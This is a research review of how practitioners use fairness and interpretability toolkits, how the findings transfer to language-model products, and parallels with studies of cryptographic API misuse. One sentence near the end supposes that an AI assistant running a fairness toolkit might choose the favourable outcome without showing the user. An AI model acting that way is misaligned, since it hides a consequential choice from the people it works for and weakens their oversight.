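Among the models that Fairkit-learn keeps, any gain in accuracy means some loss of fairness, and vice versa. The tool plots these models on a chart and leaves the choice to the user. In one example with the COMPAS data, it trained about 80 models and kept seven. Choosing a model with 63% accuracy instead of 68% raised the disparate-impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.69.

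A few of the US lenders that Black and colleagues studied searched in much the same way. Among thousands of candidate models, some will score well by luck on the records used to compare them, so a practitioner should check the chosen model on records not used in the search.

### What users chose with Fairkit-learn

Johnson and colleagues compared the tool with scikit-learn and AI Fairness 360 in an experiment with 30 undergraduates and 24 graduate students from an advanced software engineering course. Only one student reported having worked as a data scientist. For homework, each student used all three tools, each on a different dataset: COMPAS, German credit and Adult Income. The researchers varied the order of the tools between six groups so that practice would not favour any one tool.

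With each tool, students had to find the most accurate model, the fairest model, and the model that best balanced accuracy and fairness. The table gives the average scores of the models they chose for the last two tasks. Lower is better in the two columns of differences.

| Task | Tool | Accuracy | Disparate-impact ratio | Selection-rate difference | Equal-opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
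| Fairest | scikit-learn | 0.734 | 0.570 | 0.213 | 0.154 |
| Fairest | AI Fairness 360 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.200 | 0.061 |
| Fairest | Fairkit-learn | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.093 |
| Best balance | scikit-learn | 0.747 | 0.533 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Best balance | AI Fairness 360 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.258 | 0.076 |
| Best balance | Fairkit-learn | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.229 | 0.070 |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that Fairkit-learn balances fairness and accuracy better than scikit-learn or AI Fairness 360. Its advantage is large over scikit-learn on most measures, but slight over AI Fairness 360. In the balance task, Fairkit-learn's disparate-impact ratio was 0.829, compared with 0.820 for AI Fairness 360, and its accuracy was a little lower.

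Even that advantage depends on which results one compares. When students used AI Fairness 360 and looked only for fairness, they chose models with an average accuracy of 0.816, practically the same as that of the balanced models from Fairkit-learn. The AI Fairness 360 models also had smaller gaps in selection rates and equal opportunity, though a slightly lower disparate-impact ratio. Searching for Pareto-optimal models therefore had little measurable benefit over using an ordinary fairness toolkit.

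In the Fairkit-learn rows, the models students chose as the fairest were less accurate than the ones they chose as balanced, and had a worse disparate-impact ratio and a larger equal-opportunity gap. In the journal version of the paper, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that users sometimes failed to select the fairest models even when they had the information.

The contrast with scikit-learn is more useful, because scikit-learn has no fairness metrics. Without them, many students used accuracy as a sign of fairness. Eight chose a model because it had the highest accuracy, while three thought lower accuracy meant a fairer model. Fifteen described their choice as an educated guess, and seven wrote their own fairness metric. Both fairness toolkits led to better choices than scikit-learn on most measures, which is some of the clearest evidence that giving people fairness metrics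 helps.

Unlike the other metrics, the selection-rate difference hardly improved with either toolkit. The difference can stay the same while the ratio rises. Rates of 20% and 40% differ by 20 percentage points, as do rates of 80% and 100%, but the ratio is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second. Anyone claiming that a tool produces "fairer" models therefore needs to specify the metric.

The experiment also left out the decisions that newcomers got wrong in the think-aloud study. Johnson and colleagues had already chosen the protected features and decided which groups counted as privileged, so students did not have to look for proxies or work out which outcome was favourable. Fairkit-learn may help people choose among models once somebody has set the problem up correctly, but the experiment did not test whether it helps them set it up.

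### Explanations that separate evidence from starting odds

In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) redesigned the explanation instead of the search, starting from research on how people explain things to each other. People tend to say why one answer is better than another, in a few simple steps. A typical chart of importance scores shows all the features at once and covers only the answer the model gave, without comparing it to another.

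Their alternative uses the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* over its opposite, written with a bar:

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\bar h\mid e)}}_{\text{final log-odds}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}}_{\text{starting log-odds}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}}_{\text{weight of evidence}}$$

The redesigned chart draws the starting odds and the evidence as separate bars to try to prevent base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring the starting odds. For example, suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have flu, and fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among the rest. The odds of flu start at 1 to 9, and a fever doubles them to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. Someone who forgot the starting odds and read "twice as common" as odds of 2 to 1 would get 67%.

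For a model with many possible answers, the software explains the prediction in stages. It might first show why the evidence favours a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then why flu is favoured over other viral diseases. It can also combine related features, so a user sees one bar for a group of symptoms instead of dozens.

The researchers tested the tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, picked at random from 41 people who had answered a recruitment survey. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, participants used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business or lifestyle. The researchers scored the answers against a key they had written in advance.

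Seven of the ten participants struggled with the starting probabilities in the tutorial. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on this topic, and most still ignored the starting probabilities or used them incorrectly. In the main task, though, they managed to answer the questions in which those probabilities mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have got the information from the class probabilities on the screen without understanding the concept.

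Two participants answered incorrectly because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. A negative weight means the feature counts against the category, whatever the sign of the feature's value. The respondents who read SHAP values as predictions also mistook one number on a chart for another.

Scored answers are better evidence than ratings, but all ten participants used the same tool. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use these explanations after a substantial lesson, but not that they would have done worse with SHAP. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also found that participants kept switching between individual features and groups of features because each view gave them something the other did not, which is a reason to offer both.

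### Exploring and editing a GAM

Gamut, an interactive display for GAMs, also lets users move between levels of detail. Microsoft describes three linked views, which show the importance of each feature, the curve for each feature and the explanation of a single prediction. The links let a user who sees something odd in the prediction for one person look up the curve behind it.

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built the *Gamut* display as a design probe, a working prototype used to learn how people think about a task. They found that professional data scientists interpret models for different reasons and adapt their explanations to the audience, often leaving out detail to keep them simple. Participants also asked if they could use Gamut in their own work, which is evidence of demand. The other findings are useful to designers, but none of this measures whether people found more faults.

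Interactive versions of the tools did not help in the experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, so there is some reason to doubt that more interaction would. TalkToModel takes interaction further by letting people ask about a model in ordinary language. Users would not have to find the right plot, but they would still have to think of the question, and someone who sees nothing strange about age 38 has no reason to ask about it.

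*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets practitioners fix faults they find in a GAM by editing its curves by hand. They can select part of a curve and draw a straight line through it, level it, delete its effect, or force it to rise or fall steadily. Because a GAM adds up separate curves, changing one does not alter the others.

In one example, a physician and the researchers edited a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, possibly because the data included so few of them. The team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the model wrongly classified two more of the 28 affected patients as high-risk. The display also showed that those 28 were disproportionately women,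 who live longer on average.

GAM Changer has several safeguards. It recalculates accuracy after each edit, for everyone, for the people affected by the edit or for a chosen group. It keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes, and it makes them review every edit before saving the model.

The accuracy figure can still discourage a good edit if the records used to calculate it contain the fault. In the earlier example, 500 people were recorded as 38 but only 250 were that age, and the model treated the whole group as high earners. A user might level the spike so that the model predicts low earnings instead.

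| Accuracy for age 38 | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 people recorded as 38 | 65% | 35% |
| The 250 people who really are 38 | 30% | 70% |

The display would show the first row, because the software cannot identify which ages are false. A user who trusted the display would undo the repair.

Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the InterpretML library's issue board to evaluate GAM Changer. All seven had built GAMs at work. In sessions of about an hour, they watched an eight-minute tutorial, then thought aloud while trying the editing tools on a model of loan repayment. Their ratings of the tool averaged 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding, and all seven gave it a 7 for enjoyment.

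These high ratings came from people who already liked GAMs enough to follow the library's development. The study had no comparison tool, and the ratings do not show whether the edited models were better. The interviews are more informative. All seven interviewees had seen patterns in their own models that made no sense, and most were already correcting them less directly, for example by removing features or retraining with other settings. An editor would at least make those corrections visible to a colleague or auditor.

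The participants disagreed about what needed correcting. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this was plausible, since such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one of whom did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant was uncomfortable making the change without asking a finance expert.

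Either decision could be right, depending on the lender's policy and on data the participants did not have. Users can also introduce faults through the same interface they use to fix them. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful edits and call for guidelines on editing.

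### Warnings, examples and familiar code

Smaller changes would take less work than building a new tool. A library could warn users about common errors, include better examples, work like software they already know, or teach them as they use it. Most studies so far give only indirect evidence about these changes, because they tested each tool as a whole.

The spurious-signal experiment by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest to testing warnings. A general warning helped only participants who had TCAV, which let them test for a particular signal. The warning came from the researchers, not the software, but the result suggests that people need a way to act on a warning. For the tutoring model, a message that club membership alone identifies a student's sex 80% of the time would probably help more than "Check for proxies." The software could calculate that figure from the data.

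Specific warnings can produce many false alarms, because a large dataset will contain many correlated columns and unusual values, most of them harmless. A practitioner who gets 50 messages may ignore all of them. A trial of warnings should therefore count false alarms as well as the faults people catch.

Worked examples are already the main way people learn these libraries. *AI Fairness 360* describes tutorials for particular industries, and Deng and colleagues note that Fairlearn has a detailed user guide as well as technical documentation. The participants in their think-aloud study still copied code from toy examples. More examples would not necessarily help, because the problem was how people used them. An example could instead leave out the line that sets the favourable outcome, so that the code stops until the user fills it in. Users would then have to choose the outcome themselves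 instead of unknowingly accepting the example's assumption, although a hurried user could still choose the wrong value.

Worked examples may have helped a lot in the Fairkit-learn experiment, but the experiment can't show how much because every condition included them. According to the study materials on George Mason University's *Fairkit-learn* page, every notebook, including those for scikit-learn and AI Fairness 360, began with a walk-through of the tool.

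The same is true of familiar programming interfaces. AI Fairness 360's developers say that it is easier to use because its structure follows a standard data science pattern. Fairkit-learn uses the same commands as scikit-learn, which 26 of the 54 students had used before. However, all three tools in the study were built on scikit-learn, so it did not compare a familiar interface with an unfamiliar one. In the evaluation of GAM Changer, the five participants who worked in Jupyter notebooks liked being able to open the editor there. A familiar interface probably makes people more likely to use a tool, but they still need to learn what its metrics mean.

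Teaching users what the outputs mean has had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues gave their eleven data scientists a printed tutorial, and most still missed the planted faults. In the weight-of-evidence study, most participants were still unsure about starting probabilities after a 40-minute lesson, but the lesson included comprehension questions, so the researchers could see where it had failed. A library could include a similar check by having users interpret one SHAP value before they see the full plot. Someone who thought 0.6 meant a 60% chance would then be corrected before misreading the rest.

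Harrison, Hanson and Ur (2019), in *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, argue for software that helps data scientists with ethical trade-offs and records how they justify their choices. GAM Changer's edit history is one such record, and a participant thought it would help with the documents that auditors review. Experiments are still needed to show whether having to write down a reason changes the choice. People might think harder, or they might enter a perfunctory reason and continue.

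### Quick onboarding and careful use

Several of these proposals would slow users down, which conflicts with many designers' goals. Berman and colleagues found that publications about responsible-AI tools often describe busy users who need to start quickly. In one publication, the designers wanted people to be able to try features "without reading documentation". In others, they wanted their tool to fit existing workflows with little or no new code.

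Many of these tools are supposed to make practitioners reflect on how they usually work and change it. A tool that fits perfectly into an existing routine may leave that routine unchanged. If a practitioner normally drops the sex column and moves on, software that only speeds this up doesn't change the practice. Ease of use can also encourage over-trust, as it may have for the data scientists who accepted a plot because it looked clear.

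A practitioner with a deadline may abandon a toolkit that requires an hour of reading, and will then have no fairness metrics at all. The students who had only scikit-learn show what that can lead to. The sensible compromise is to save time on steps that need no judgement, such as installing the library or calculating 70 metrics, and to spend some of it on choosing the groups, the favourable outcome and the metric. These choices take minutes if somebody asks the right questions, and an error in any of them can invalidate everything that follows.

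This compromise is plausible but needs testing. A usability study would probably make it look worse, because participants would take longer with the version that interrupted them and might rate it lower. To find out whether the interruption is worthwhile, researchers would have to plant faults in the data and count how many of those faults participants caught with and without it.

Even a good result in such an experiment would not show whether the tool helps at work. Berman and colleagues point out that most evaluations have one person use a tool alone, whereas practitioners build models in teams and may need a manager's support to act on a result. They suggest learning from education research, which also studies interventions in complicated organizations. Researchers run randomized trials in schools even though policies change and pupils move between classes during a trial, and the US Department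 of Education maintains a public repository of assessments of these trials.

A similar trial of a fairness toolkit could randomly assign product teams to a redesigned version or the ordinary one, then have independent reviewers inspect the models each team launched. If 40% of models built with the ordinary version contained an overlooked proxy and the redesign cut that to 20%, the trial would need about 82 teams in each group, with one model per team, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable teams, so several companies would have to take part. Both versions would also have to stay unchanged until the trial ended, which is difficult for open-source projects that release updates every few months.

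## Do the findings hold for tools built for language models?

Most of the studies so far concerned models that give each person or image a score or a category. Many practitioners now build products on large language models, which write text in response to an instruction called a prompt. The standard metrics in AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn require a decision or a score for each person, not a piece of text.

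### One prompt, two letters

Suppose a hospital's software sends a language model the prompt "Write a short reference for Emma, who worked here as a nurse for three years." The letter praises her kindness, but when the name is changed to James, it praises his leadership. The model wrote a letter for each of them, so the selection rate is 100% for both.

To compare the letters, a practitioner has to think of a yes-or-no question to ask about each one, and has to generate many letters because the same prompt can produce different text each time. Here are invented results for 100 letters per name.

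| Question | Emma, yes | James, yes | Emma divided by James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the letter recommend the nurse? | 98 | 98 | 1.00 |
| Does it mention leadership? | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Does it mention kindness? | 80 | 40 | 2.00 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the model passes the first question and fails the second. The third result is hard to interpret without knowing whether employers value kindness in a nurse more than leadership. Equal opportunity is even harder to apply because nobody has recorded what a correct letter would contain.

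It is also unclear which groups to compare. The two names stand for women and men, but the letters might also differ for names that suggest a foreign origin. They might also harm applicants who compete with James for a job. If the hospital finds a problem, it probably can't retrain the model, because another company owns it. The hospital can only change the prompt or check the letters before sending them.

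Standard fairness metrics still work if the model's reply is itself a decision, such as "interview" or "reject". *LangFair* (2025) introduces a fairness package for other replies, arguing that existing toolkits are not tailored to generated text that depends on context. The package calculates metrics from the model's responses to the practitioner's own prompts, since a test without them would not represent how the product behaves. The practitioner still has to choose suitable prompts and metrics.

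Practitioners find these choices difficult. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that generative AI has widened gaps in knowledge and training. Practitioners struggled to define a "fair output" when a model could write almost anything and the affected groups were unclear. User-experience researchers and policy officers found generative models harder to understand than earlier classifiers. This evidence comes mostly from practitioners' own accounts, so it shows where they feel unsure but not how much their skills fall short.

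The review also reports that practitioners wanted to evaluate whole chatbot conversations, including whether the tone suits the situation and whether the chatbot manipulates people emotionally. Standard fairness libraries largely lack functions for this. Checking replies one at a time could miss a chatbot that asks some customers for one more document at every turn, because each request looks reasonable by itself.

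### How teams judge the text

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models. Most used another company's model. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out the system and judging its replies by feel. None ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes.

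Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models rather than bad practice. That is reasonable for judging whether a fictional character sounds convincing, one participant's task, but the case is much weaker for detecting differences between groups. In the hospital example, the true rates of mentioning leadership are 60% for James's letters and 30% for Emma's. If someone read five letters for each name, James's would still mention leadership no more often than Emma's about 25% of the time.

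The title refers to the difficulty teams had after evaluation, when they had collected data but could not use it to improve the system because they couldn't tell which part had failed. If a chatbot tells an employee the wrong holiday allowance, the search step may have found an old policy, the prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have misread the right document. A thumbs-down from the employee doesn't show which of these happened.

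These practitioners chose a few measures that they could act on or explain to colleagues, unlike the eleven in Balayn and colleagues' interviews who wanted to use every fairness metric. One data scientist reported only the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, to give colleagues a single number, "even though they don't understand what an F1 score is necessarily". A single number is easier to present, but colleagues who don't know what it measures cannot tell when it is misleading.

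### Standards that change during grading

Practitioners can automate some of this work by writing checks that pass or fail each output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this, EvalGen, and studied how nine practitioners used it. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and a language model then writes several possible checks for each one. Each check is either Python code or a prompt that asks a language model to grade the output. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

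All the participants had built language-model products. They received 100 tweets and a prompt telling a model to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. They had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud.

Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and identify five participants who added or reinterpreted criteria as they graded. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only most to be.

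A change like this can make a good check look bad. EvalGen reports two figures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{bad outputs that fail the check}}{\text{all bad outputs}}\qquad \text{false failure rate}=\frac{\text{good outputs that fail the check}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

Suppose a participant grades 20 outputs by the strict rule and marks eight as bad, and the check fails exactly those eight. Its coverage is 100% and its false failure rate is zero. Under the looser rule, five of the eight become acceptable. The same check now fails five of 17 good outputs, so its false failure rate is 29%, above the 20% limit EvalGen used when choosing checks.

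Criteria drift could mean that people were learning what they wanted, or lowering their standards to suit the model. The study can't distinguish between these because it had no agreed set of correct grades. To find out which, researchers could show the same outputs to different people in different orders. If those who saw the worst outputs first ended up with looser rules, that would suggest the model's mistakes had lowered their standards.

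People could also write the same rule and mean different things. One participant did not want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both received a check that looked only for the symbol, so the results matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

When participants reviewed the results for all 100 tweets, eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs that had failed a check. This can reveal false alarms, but not bad outputs that passed. Participants were not especially trusting, though, giving an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the checks matched their grades. They had volunteered through a post about validating such checks, so they were probably more alert to the problem than most practitioners.

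### Thinking about harm while writing a prompt

EvalGen helps people test an output they already have. Farsight is used earlier, while people are still writing the prompt, to consider who might be harmed. It displays an alert symbol, news articles about similar AI incidents, and possible uses and harms generated by a language model. Users can expand the uses and harms into an editable diagram that also shows the people affected. Farsight Lite, a simpler version, has only the symbol and a sidebar.

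In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first consulted ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without that expertise did.

They then tested the tool with 42 other employees, half of them software engineers and only one a data scientist. Each participant first listed, without help, the harms an email summarizer might cause. They then considered a classifier for toxic text with the help of Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they listed harms for an article summarizer without help. The researchers assigned 14 people to each tool, at random apart from scheduling constraints.

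| Tool used for the middle task | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The increases with both versions of Farsight were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from each other, but the gap between the software and the guide is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Their evidence is stronger than what Balayn and colleagues could get from their tutorial, because it includes a comparison group that did the same tasks with a different kind of help.

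Listing more harms is useful only if the extra ones matter. Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored each harm's likelihood and severity, and the averages did not change significantly. The researchers infer that quality stayed the same, but the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a change in quality.

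Participants also listed about four more harms while using Farsight than while using the guide, but this comparison is less informative because the count included Farsight's suggestions that participants had accepted. The final task avoids this problem, but it took place only minutes later, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Farsight does not help users prevent the harms they find, although some participants thought of remedies themselves, such as letting people appeal when the classifier removed their posts.

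### Looking inside a language model

Interpretability interfaces for language models show parts of the calculation that produces each word. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), users can copy an internal state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. For instance, they can test which part of the model causes it to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

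The researchers compared PatchLens with another teaching interface, Transformer Explainer, in a study of 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens group also reported less mental demand, but the comparison of how much each group knew afterwards was inconclusive, so the study does not clearly show that exploring more led to learning more.

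In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) added AI-written explanations to complex diagrams. Users' comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with their experience with language models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the system lowered barriers for beginners. This is weak evidence, because experience might not have helped without the explanations either. Testing that would require a comparison group that didn't receive them.

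For models that write code, *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) reports that 89% of practitioners thought its explanations could be useful for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). As with GAM Changer, this result reflects practitioners' opinions about usefulness. None of the results from these three interfaces shows whether a practitioner could use one to find a fault in a language model.

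### Asking an assistant to explain the plot

Language models can also explain the output of older tools, for example by turning a SHAP plot into a paragraph. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, note that developers of such systems had evaluated them only with ratings, comprehension surveys and automated grading. The paper's own experiments used language models in place of human readers, so they are not evidence about people. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a controlled study with human users, but it too measures how well people feel they understand a plot and how much they trust the system.

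In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's advice. Some could explore explanations, including SHAP values, on a dashboard, while others got them through a chat interface. Chat users understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Using a language model to power the chat interface made this over-reliance worse.

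He et al. suggest that the explanations made people think they understood the model more deeply than they did. Practitioners might react the same way, but the task was designed for laypeople, who were asked to judge applicants rather than look for faults in the model.

Developers have also built assistants that run the analysis. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents one that chooses an interpretability tool to answer a question about a language model, though the abstract reports no test with users. There seems to be no published study of practitioners using an AI assistant to run a fairness toolkit. Such an assistant could ask about proxies, which newcomers overlooked in the think-aloud study. It could also choose the favourable outcome without showing the user, who would then have no reason to question the choice.

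### What carries over from tabular data

Some of the earlier findings now have counterparts among people who work with language models, while others remain inferences.

| Finding from tabular models | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|
| Newcomers rarely think about harm unprompted | Observed among prompt writers at Google |
| Explanations can encourage over-reliance | Observed among laypeople using a chat assistant for loan decisions, but only inferred for practitioners |
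| Practitioners misread explanation plots | Inferred |
| Practitioners drop a sensitive feature and overlook proxies | Inferred |

The inference about proxies is plausible because text contains so many of them. If a team deleted Emma's name from the prompt, a mention of maternity leave would still suggest that the nurse was a woman. Relying on that deletion would be the same mistake as relying on dropping a column from a dataset.

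Practitioners are also likely to misread SHAP values for text, because SHAP's mathematical limits do not depend on the kind of data. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, giving 0.5 with no words known, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.7 with "not bad". Averaged over both orders of adding the words, the SHAP values are +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". Someone who took these values as the meanings of the words would conclude that "not" is praise and "bad" is almost neutral. Most readers would notice this mistake in a two-word phrase, but it would be much harder to spot in a page of text.

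## Are these the failures that security research found among software developers?

Software developers also depend on libraries for encryption, which few of them fully understand. Specialists write cryptographic libraries, as they do fairness toolkits, but developers still have to choose the settings. A bad choice usually produces no error message. The app runs, the data look scrambled, and the weakness stays hidden until a specialist or an attacker looks for it.

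Security researchers have searched finished apps for such mistakes and run experiments to find out why developers make them. If practitioners make the same kinds of mistakes with machine-learning tools, remedies from security might help them too.

### Mistakes in finished apps

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) built a program that checks Android apps against six rules for using cryptography. One rule forbids fixed encryption keys in an app's code, where anyone who downloads the app can find them. Of 11,748 apps that used cryptographic functions, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

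Another rule forbids ECB mode, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks and turns identical blocks into identical output. Suppose a clinic's app encrypts each patient's test result as one block. Every "positive" looks the same after encryption, so someone who knows one patient's result can identify everyone else who shares it without breaking the encryption. Developers could use ECB without choosing it, because Java and Android both defaulted to it when developers asked for AES, a strong encryption method, without naming a mode.

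A later scan by Columbia University researchers found that all 1,780 popular Android apps they tested broke at least one of 26 cryptography rules, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*. But breaking a rule does not always leave an app open to attack. Help Net Security's article of the same title reports that the researchers examined 28 of the apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable.

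### Code that works but isn't secure

Scans count mistakes but don't show why developers made them. To study one possible cause, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, controlled where 54 Android programmers could look for help. Most were students, though 14 had current or recent programming jobs. The researchers assigned the participants in rotation to use the official Android documentation, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, two books, or any source they liked.

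Each participant had four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked. In one, the app could not connect to a server because the certificate that proves the server's identity had the wrong name on it. A programmer could make an exception for that server alone or make the app accept any certificate. Both changes remove the error, but accepting any certificate lets an attacker impersonate the server.

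Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give the results in a magazine article about the experiment. The table converts them into counts.

| Source of help | Tasks | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working or not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 52 | 18 | 3 | 31 |
| Books | 56 | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Stack Overflow | 56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Free choice | 52 | 19 | 10 | 23 |

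The Stack Overflow group and the documentation group each produced 18 secure solutions. Acar and colleagues emphasize that these were only 51% of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions, compared with 86% of the documentation group's. The percentages differ because the Stack Overflow group produced 14 more insecure solutions than the documentation group, which more often had nothing that worked. Some people with only the documentation or a book could explain the secure approach but couldn't turn it into code. Telling developers to avoid Stack Overflow would therefore prevent insecure code partly by preventing working code, which few employers would accept.

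At least one participant knowingly used an insecure snippet, saying "I know this is a very bad idea". Others had little chance of learning about the danger. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow threads with ready-to-use code, ten contained only insecure examples, and only three of those ten discussed the security implications. The professionals wrote working code slightly more often than the other participants, but their working code was about equally secure.

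### Five libraries for the same tasks

A badly designed library could also cause mistakes. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this with 256 Python developers recruited through GitHub. About three quarters wrote software as part of their main job. The researchers assigned each developer one of five libraries and described an app for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places, so participants knew that security mattered.

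Three of the libraries were marketed as easy to use, partly because they gave developers fewer choices. The table compares each library with PyCrypto, the most downloaded of the five, on tasks that used a single secret key.

| Library | Claimed to be easy to use | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26* | 2.20 |
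| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 | 19.34* |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10* | 24.54* |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 | 11.29* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from PyCrypto. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 25 doesn't multiply the chance by 25. If 20% of working PyCrypto solutions were secure, 25 times the odds would mean that about 86% were secure.

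The simpler libraries led to more secure code, but one of them, Keyczar, was so poorly documented that most participants could not produce working code with it. One called the documentation "awful". A developer who gives up on Keyczar might switch to PyCrypto and write less secure code. The results for cryptography.io also suggest that fewer choices help. Its simple layer handled tasks with a single key, but tasks with a pair of keys mostly required a complex layer, and on those tasks the library's security advantage over PyCrypto nearly vanished.

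The estimates for Keyczar are less certain than they appear in the table. Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, only 256 finished with valid answers, and Keyczar users were more likely to drop out than PyCrypto users. The Keyczar users who stayed may have been unusually capable, and they produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure.

After the tasks, participants judged the security of their own code. In 78 of 396 cases (20%), they thought it was secure when it wasn't. Neither the choice of library nor a background in security significantly predicted this error.

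### Passwords that nobody asked to protect

The developers in the library experiment knew they had to protect data. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when nobody mentions protection. They asked 20 computer science students to write the registration function for a social network, and later extended the study to 40 students.

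A secure program stores a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the database does not get the passwords. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming interfaces are to use.

Fourteen of the 20 students who had been told attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 who hadn't. If the instruction had no effect, a gap this large would occur about once in 4,000 experiments. *Don't Blame Developers!* adds that half the students used Spring, a framework with built-in support for secure password storage. Programmers have to switch this support on, so the protection still depends on their remembering to use it.

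Students might have been more careful in a paid job, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) repeated the task with freelancers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. The offer in the title makes protection optional. Encryption is also the wrong method, because anyone who obtains the key can recover the password.

### Which failures match?

The security experiments offer counterparts to five failures seen in studies of interpretability tools and fairness toolkits.

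| Failure | Security finding | Machine-learning finding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied example code | 17 of 35 working solutions from the Stack Overflow group were insecure | Most newcomers to fairness toolkits copied code from toy examples | Partial |
| False confidence | Developers wrongly thought 78 of 396 solutions were secure | Data scientists were confident in their reading of plots but missed most faults in the data | Close |
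| Too many options | Libraries with fewer choices mostly led to more secure code | 11 of 30 practitioners would use every available fairness metric | Partial |
| Protection omitted unless requested | 2 of 20 students attempted secure storage without being asked, 14 of 20 when asked | Newcomers rarely thought about fairness before a tutorial | Close |
| Trust because of popularity | The most downloaded library was among the least secure | Several data scientists trusted a tool because others used it | Suggestive only |

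False confidence is a close match because researchers in both fields knew the right answer and could compare it with what people believed. But the security figure counts individual mistakes that developers thought were secure, while Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study averaged data scientists' confidence ratings. The study therefore gives no percentage of overconfidence to compare with the developers' figure.

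Software developers and machine-learning practitioners both also leave out protections, but asking for them may achieve less in machine learning. A student told to store passwords securely can look up an accepted method. Participants in the think-aloud study by Deng and colleagues knew they had to work on fairness, but they had no standard procedure that would have led them to look for proxies.

Copying is only a partial match because Deng and colleagues did not measure how often it made an analysis wrong. In security research, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced copied insecure snippets into 196,403 Android apps.

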